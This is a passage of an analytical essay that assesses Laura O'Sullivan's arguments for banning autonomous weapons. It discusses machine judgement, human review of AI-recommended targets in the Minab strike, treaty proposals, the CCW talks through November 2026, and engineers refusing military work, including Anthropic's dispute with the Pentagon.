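O'Sullivan's main example of moral judgement is a civilian whom terrorists have forced to work for them. She writes that a robot would detect the weapon in the civilian's hands and shoot, while a soldier can think about how to react. In Geneva, she added the examples of a surrendering soldier and a civilian who becomes a combatant by joining the fighting. She said a machine would never understand such situations.

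Surrender is the easiest of these for a machine to recognise. People usually show it with raised hands or a white flag, so the problem is largely one of computer vision, apart from tricks and signs that the camera cannot see. A civilian who joins the fighting is harder to recognise because the timing matters. Under the laws of war, civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities and regain it afterwards. One image of a person beside a rifle does not establish whether that person is taking a direct part at that moment.

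Coercion may be invisible to a soldier as well as a machine, but the soldier might know that the local militia forces farmers to carry weapons, and might shout a warning or wait. The law is not much help because it is generally based on what a person does, not on whether they do it willingly, so a machine that obeyed it perfectly could still shoot a coerced farmer. This is O'Sullivan's strongest case because she is asking for mercy that the law does not require.

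Her account of the technology is out of date. In 2019, she wrote that the best object localization software could process a video and output "I found a person", and nothing else. As of 2026, vision-language models, which take in images and answer in text, can describe a man with a rifle on his back and his hands in the air, suggest that he is surrendering, and answer questions about the scene. A model that is also given a report about the militia can raise the possibility of coercion. These models still make mistakes, and they cannot describe details that a small, blurred drone image does not show.

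The judgement O'Sullivan means goes beyond description. Someone who reads "armed man, possibly coerced" must still decide whether that doubt justifies holding fire when the man may kill a soldier in the next minute. Models can answer that question too, and give reasons. If O'Sullivan is claiming that their answers will be bad, researchers can test the claim, and "never" was far too confident. She may instead mean that a machine can produce the right words about mercy without having any, and no test result would count against that claim.

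O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, takes the second position. She argues that a machine would only mimic compassion and that human dignity requires a person to be present when the decision to kill is made. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser similarly argue that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to code and that a weapon cannot act for the right reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both their argument and Sparrow's. The claim about code is weaker now, because current models learn from examples and do not need a programmer to write down every moral rule.

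The point about reasons depends on who does the killing. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow grants that the strongest form of the respect argument requires seeing the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only the means by which its commanders kill, the objection rests on conventions about what respect demands, although he thinks those are enough to justify a ban. O'Sullivan treats the weapon as a means when she says "that's on us", so her objection has to be about the people who launch it. She can object, without any theory of machine minds, that these people decide to kill before they know whom the weapon will meet, so nobody ever considers whether to spare that person.

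Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, thinks machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire while there is doubt. It also does not shoot early out of fear or take revenge for a dead friend. As Simpson and Müller put Arkin's case, using the machines is justified so long as fewer people die than if humans had fought.

The argument is plausible for crimes that soldiers commit in panic or rage. It is weaker for the coerced farmer, whom a soldier might spare out of pity. A machine without anger would also feel no reluctance if a commander ordered it to carry out a massacre. Arkin could answer that designers can build in a refusal to attack protected people. That refusal would work only when the machine recognised them, so the argument again depends on the evidence about error. It also would not have prevented the mistakes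 that come from bad information, which people can make without being frightened or angry.

### Supervision at machine speed

O'Sullivan directs her argument about speed at the person on the loop. She writes that a machine performs thousands of calculations in the time it takes to blink, and that early experiments with drone swarms produced a different outcome each time, however the drones communicated. People press the button, watch, and afterwards try to understand what happened.

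The ICRC says supervision works only if the operator knows what is going on, has enough time to intervene and has some means of doing so. If a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour picks a target 140 metres away, the supervisor has about five seconds to look at the image, understand it and send a command to stop. If 20 drones pick targets in one minute, the supervisor has an average of three seconds for each. Sparrow predicted in 2007 that decisions in some kinds of combat, especially air combat, would come faster than any person could make them.

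Not every autonomous weapon has to be this fast. A drone that circles for hours could show its operator a target and wait a minute before diving. But a force that wants autonomy so it can react first would have little use for the delay.

Peter Asaro gave the diplomats a stricter standard in ICRAC's statement of 26 March 2019. For every attack, a person should know the situation around the target and be able to react to changes. That person should also take an active part, with enough time to think about the target and the likely harm, and have a way to stop the attack quickly. O'Connell attributes a similar standard to Noel Sharkey and observes that it amounts to a ban on autonomous weapons. Much human approval would also fall short of this standard, because someone who clicks "yes" every few seconds is formally in the loop but has no time to think.

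Even people who have enough time to question a machine's suggestion may not do so. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over other evidence. The ICRC lists this bias as one reason why supervision is "not a panacea". Another is the "moral buffer", the sense of distance from a killing that a machine can give its operator. Better software can make automation bias worse, since a reviewer who has seen 99 correct recommendations has little reason to check the next one carefully.

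### Human review before the Minab strike

The fullest recent evidence on human review concerns decision-support software used in the war with Iran, not an autonomous weapon. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, a later product of Project Maven, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons for them, after which people approved the strikes.

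One of those strikes hit the elementary school in Minab. According to Bloomberg's sources in the internal review, summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some staff at US Central Command trusted the recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes instead of the hours it had taken in earlier wars, and specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site.

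Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. One person checking them for 24 hours without a break would have had less than a minute and a half for each. Twenty people sharing the work could have spent almost half an hour on each. How carefully humans review a list therefore depends on staffing as well as software, and Bloomberg linked the specialists' absence partly to staff cuts.

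Automation bias is only part of the explanation. The Decoder, citing a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets. CNN's sources, quoted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". If both accounts are right, people trusted the computer's recommendation but ignored its warnings, which haste would explain better than a general faith in machines.

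Central Command, the Maven office and the software company Palantir have since made dozens of changes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven can now flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian, but it still cannot correct the military's official databases. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select targets independently and that commanders decide on strikes. Retired general David Petraeus also said he believed a person made the final call at Minab.

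So the strike had the human decision-maker O'Sullivan calls for, and its likely cause is an old record that anyone can understand. Even so, there has been no public answer. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that investigators would interview everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the attack. More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had not directly accepted blame. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. The Pentagon had still not published its findings on 23 October.

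An official told CNN, in a report carried by Egypt Independent, that the failures went back years and involved possible missteps at several levels. This complicates the view that the chain of command reliably establishes who is responsible. When an analyst, a database manager, a software supplier, a planner and a commander all contribute to a decision, each can blame the others. O'Sullivan is right that a soldier can be held accountable, but at Minab people made the decision, and eight months later no one had publicly answered for it.

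## The case for a ban and for refusing military work

O'Sullivan wants a ban rather than better engineering, because she thinks autonomy makes wars easier to start, distances people from the killing they order, and would let cheap swarms kill on the scale of a city. An accurate weapon with good records and a supervisor who isn't rushed would meet many of her other objections. But better software could add to these three dangers, since governments are more tempted by a weapon that works.

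### Escalation and swarms

In the ACLU essay, O'Sullivan argues that a government is more willing to kill when its own soldiers are not at risk. This is plausible, but it isn't specific to autonomy. Cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones already keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger, and her definition of autonomous weapons excludes both. Unmanned weapons can also make restraint easier. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. That decision would have been much harder if a pilot had died.

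Autonomy reduces the number of people an attack requires. If every drone needs its own pilot, a force with 1,000 pilots can fly about 1,000 drones at once. Without pilots, the limit is how many drones it can build and launch.

O'Sullivan also says that distance creates a psychological barrier between the people who dispatch drones and their targets. To show how hard people find it to kill, she cites *Men Against Fire* (1947) by the US Army historian S.L.A. Marshall. She says he reported that over 70% of bullets fired in the Second World War were not aimed with intent to kill. Marshall actually wrote that no more than about a quarter of the infantrymen who could have fired their weapons did so, which doesn't show that soldiers aimed to miss.

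Historians doubt that Marshall measured even this. Roger Spiller, in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (1988), found no sign of statistics in Marshall's surviving notebooks, and an officer who usually attended his interviews with troops did not remember him asking who had fired. Marshall later put the share who fired in Korea at more than half. So even by his own account, armies could overcome much of the reluctance without robots.

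O'Sullivan's argument doesn't depend on Marshall's number. Her other example is the firing squad, in which several people shoot so that none of them knows who killed the prisoner. The owner of a drone that picks its own target can have a similar doubt. A remote pilot is just as far away but may watch the target for days and then see the strike on a screen. Autonomy could remove the watching too.

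Her account of swarms is partly fanciful. She imagines 3D printers producing millions of tiny robots, each thousands of times faster than a human, that overwhelm a city in minutes. A printer can make a drone's frame but not its battery or explosive, and faster computation does not make a drone fly faster. Small drones also have short ranges, so somebody would have to bring the swarm close to the city. Producing millions of drones is less far-fetched than it was in 2019, since Ukraine's government says the country built more than a million in 2024, but most of those needed pilots. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used.

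### The comparison with biological weapons

O'Sullivan wants governments to ban autonomous weapons "to the same degree as biological ones". The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members even to develop or stockpile germ weapons. Her comparison is fair in that both kinds of weapon could kill many people cheaply and both come from technology with ordinary uses. A laboratory that makes vaccines has much of the equipment a germ-weapons programme needs. The treaty leaves vaccine research legal because its prohibitions depend on the purpose of the work, and a ban on autonomous weapons could leave computer vision legal in the same way.

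The comparison is weaker on the harm the weapons do. Nobody can direct an epidemic to spare civilians, whereas the Harpy attacks radars. Armies also had less to lose by giving up germ weapons, which act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the side that releases them. They would lose much more under a ban on autonomous drones, which can reach their targets despite jamming.

Countries might also cheat on a ban. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. Autonomy could be even easier to hide, because a software update might let a drone that now needs human approval attack without it.

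Anti-personnel mines are a closer match. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans mines that a person sets off by stepping on them or coming near, but not mines designed for vehicles. O'Sullivan excluded mines from her definition of autonomous weapons, but the treaty she later described makes a similar distinction between people and other targets.

### What a treaty would forbid

O'Sullivan gave Angwin five terms for a treaty in 2021:

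- People must keep meaningful control over the use of force "in all contexts".
- Autonomous weapons must not attack people.
- Nobody may use them in inhabited areas.
- Drones must not select people by face, identity or ethnicity.
- Rocket and missile defences are exempt.

Human Rights Watch explains that "use of force" appears in both the laws of war and human rights law, so the obligation in the first term would also bind the police. The fourth term adds little if the second is in force, but it would matter if governments accepted only the narrower rule. O'Sullivan's worst case is genocide by drones that sort people by ethnicity. Her own terms make the exemption necessary, because a battery that protects a city operates in an inhabited area.

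The campaign's current demands are close to hers. Stop Killer Robots' *our policies* asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, such as those with no limit on where or how long they operate. It also asks for a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people, even under human control. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal if their users understood the weapon and the place where they were using it. This condition is more flexible than O'Sullivan's rule about inhabited areas but harder to enforce, because it is easier to establish where a drone flew than what its operator understood.

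ICRAC takes much the same position. Its vice-chair Peter Asaro told a UN meeting in May 2025 that, under careful regulation and human supervision, weapons could autonomously target military vehicles and installations, but not people or civilian objects that an army is using. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) writes that the aim "is not to ban all autonomous weapons". The Harpy could therefore stay in service, although O'Sullivan used it as an example in 2019, when she was asking for an outright ban on the technology.

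Asaro would let a machine choose a tank as a target but not a soldier. He says that the purpose of attacking a tank is to remove a threat, even if the crew may die, while the purpose of a weapon that targets people is to kill them. But someone who shoots an armed enemy may also want only to remove a threat, and the difference in purpose doesn't help a tank crew who are killed. A better, more practical reason is that a tank is a military object by design, while a person may be a civilian, or be wounded or surrendering. This reason depends on how well machines can recognise such people, though, and Asaro's appeal to human dignity was supposed to make that irrelevant.

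Matthew Breay Bolton, another ICRAC member, asks in a statement the group published whether a treaty should include duties to help victims and clean up contaminated land, as many recent weapons treaties do. O'Sullivan's list includes neither duty. A duty to pay for an injured civilian's care could apply even when nobody can establish who was to blame.

### The arms-race objection

Clarifai's chief executive defended the company's military work partly by pointing to China. O'Sullivan concedes in the NBC essay that fears about Russia and China are understandable, but she understates the strength of this objection.

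If two states are rivals, each does better to build autonomous weapons, whatever the other does, even if both would be safer with no such weapons. A state without them risks defeat if its rival builds them, and a state that builds them gains an advantage if its rival holds back. A treaty would help if each state could check on the other, but an inspector cannot tell from a drone's exterior whether it waits for human approval, so a government that keeps its promise could lose to one that breaks it.

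The war in Ukraine has made this more persuasive. Ukraine did not choose the war, and automatic guidance has greatly improved its drones' chances of hitting a target despite jamming. If Ukraine gave up further autonomy while Russia pursued it, more Ukrainians might die. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty since 2025 because of the threat from Russia, which never joined it.

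In the NBC essay, O'Sullivan replies by proposing to combine a ban with research into countermeasures. A government will break a ban if the military advantage outweighs the sanctions and the damage to its reputation. Suppose the advantage is worth 10 to the government and these penalties amount to a loss of 4, so it builds the weapon. If countermeasures cut the advantage to 3, the government is better off obeying, even with the same penalties. This is a good answer to the problem of trust, because countermeasures also protect a country whose rival cheats.

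Her examples are less convincing than the principle. She suggests changing camouflage, laying artificial turf in the desert and putting inflatable porcupines on armoured vehicles to confuse software that has never seen them. These disguises might work for a while, but Maven's developers recovered some of its lost accuracy in Ukraine by retraining it on new images, and an enemy could retrain its software on images of the disguises. The defenders would then need new ones, which would also be an arms race, though a less dangerous one. Jamming already works against piloted drones, but it has even encouraged autonomy.

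O'Sullivan's plan for countermeasures is also in tension with her ACLU essay, in which she wrote four months earlier that people would have no way to defend themselves against a swarm. The plan fails if that is true of armies, but she may mean only individuals, as she said in 2021. Armies can buy interceptors and camouflage their tanks, which someone walking down the street can't do.

A disguise might also hide tanks from a swarm hunting tanks, but it would be useless against a swarm sent to kill everyone in a district, which barely needs to recognise anything. Countermeasures could therefore make the weapons less useful in battle while leaving them almost as useful for massacres. O'Sullivan has to rely mainly on the ban and its penalties to prevent massacres.

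Her better argument for persuading powerful states is that they won't be the only ones with autonomous drones. A cheap weapon narrows the gap between a superpower and a militia. In 1969, some Americans made a similar case for giving up biological weapons, arguing that cheap means of mass killing would mostly help countries that could not afford nuclear weapons. O'Sullivan's argument gives the United States a reason to want a ban on small armed drones, but not on expensive autonomous aircraft that few others can build.

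### The UN talks from 2019 to 2026

O'Sullivan told Angwin that the CCW had banned cluster munitions and blinding lasers. She was right about the lasers, which CCW members banned in 1995. But governments banned cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, through a separate treaty adopted in Dublin in 2008. Norway had started the negotiations for that treaty outside the CCW because talks inside it were making no progress.

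The mistake makes the CCW look more capable than it is. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites *The Guardian*'s finding that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. A 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions comes closest to an exception.

The campaigners were already asking for more in O'Sullivan's first year. In ICRAC's *Statement at Informal Consultations of the August 2019 CCW GGE on LAWS* (2019), Asaro urged the chair to aim for a legally binding instrument rather than a "normative framework" of unstated legal status, and complained that the chair's draft did not mention human control.

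By 2021, O'Sullivan had identified the United States, Russia, China, Australia and Israel as consistent opponents of a ban, and said India had recently joined them. She thought the division was between countries that could afford drone armies and those that feared becoming targets. That explanation doesn't fit the seven states that pressed for treaty negotiations in 2026, because they included Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand, which are all rich enough to buy drones.

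Support grew mostly outside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) records that in October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a binding treaty by 2026. That December, 152 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on the weapons. In August 2026, Guterres and the Red Cross repeated their appeal, without asking for a blanket ban. They warned that "the risks have intensified", according to Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026).

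By then, 130 countries supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). Sixty-six CCW members had said they were ready to negotiate from a draft prepared by government experts. The campaign pointed out that under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of 65 members could call a negotiating conference without consensus. But the draft did not deal with weapons that target people, so it would not have met O'Sullivan's "bare minimum" even if every state had accepted it.

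The CCW's review conference met in Geneva that November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail how the wording narrowed, though its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

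Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) shows that campaigners now want to try another forum. O'Sullivan said in 2021 that the Campaign was starting to consider this. Changing forums worked for the cluster-munitions treaty, but a treaty made this way may leave out major military powers. The United States, Russia and China never joined that one, and both sides in the war in Ukraine have fired cluster munitions, some of them American.

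On 21 November 2026, the states agreed to give experts two years to draft rules but left undecided whether the rules would be legally binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

### Refusing to supply dual-use technology

O'Sullivan thinks engineers should withhold their work if there is no ban. In the ACLU essay, she refuses to work for any company that takes part in Maven or otherwise contributes "dual-use" research, which has both civilian and military uses, to the Pentagon. Software that finds vehicles in aerial video can help an army count them or attack them. She says a technology worker has "absolutely no way" to tell which it will be used for. She wants policymakers to promise to stop pursuing autonomous weapons. A ban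 that she trusted would therefore remove much of her reason for refusing.

Nearly all computer vision has both civilian and military uses, and an army can buy the software Clarifai sells to shops or read published research. Refusing work only because its eventual use is uncertain would therefore rule out too much. O'Sullivan sensibly refuses only the customer most likely to build the weapons, but her argument therefore depends on how likely the misuse is. Maven's history partly supports her suspicion. In 2019 she thought the project might only be "counting things", as the Pentagon said, or might be a targeting system for autonomous drones. It became software that recommends targets for people to approve, which is much closer to killing than counting is, but is not an autonomous weapon.

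One objection is that somebody else will supply the technology. Google left Maven, and O'Sullivan herself wrote in 2019 that Microsoft and Amazon were working on it. Someone who takes over from a worried engineer may also be less careful about errors. She could answer that people may refuse to take part in something wrong even if they can't prevent it. That is a good defence of her conscience, but it doesn't protect anyone from drones. Refusal will affect the weapons only if it spreads until replacements become scarce or expensive. There is no sign that O'Sullivan's resignation slowed Maven, but it gave her an audience among diplomats.

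A more serious difficulty is that accurate tools might spare civilians. If an army is going to attack anyway, worse software could mean more deaths, and such a project needed O'Sullivan's experience of finding gaps in training data. But this holds only if the software makes attacks safer and commanders don't respond by attacking more often. The evidence on Maven does not establish either condition. An engineer could reasonably ask to see test results and rules of use before helping, and refuse if the customer kept them secret.

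A supplier can also sell to the military on conditions, as Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to do. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded that it accept "all lawful uses", Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply-chain risk on 3 March. O'Sullivan's refusal was broader, since she rejected the military as a customer. The dispute supports her doubt that suppliers can control what the military does with their work, because the Pentagon would not accept Anthropic's limits. In August, a federal court in California found a parallel designation to be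 unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). But on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Claude's exclusion by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, argued on 20 November that the court probably would.
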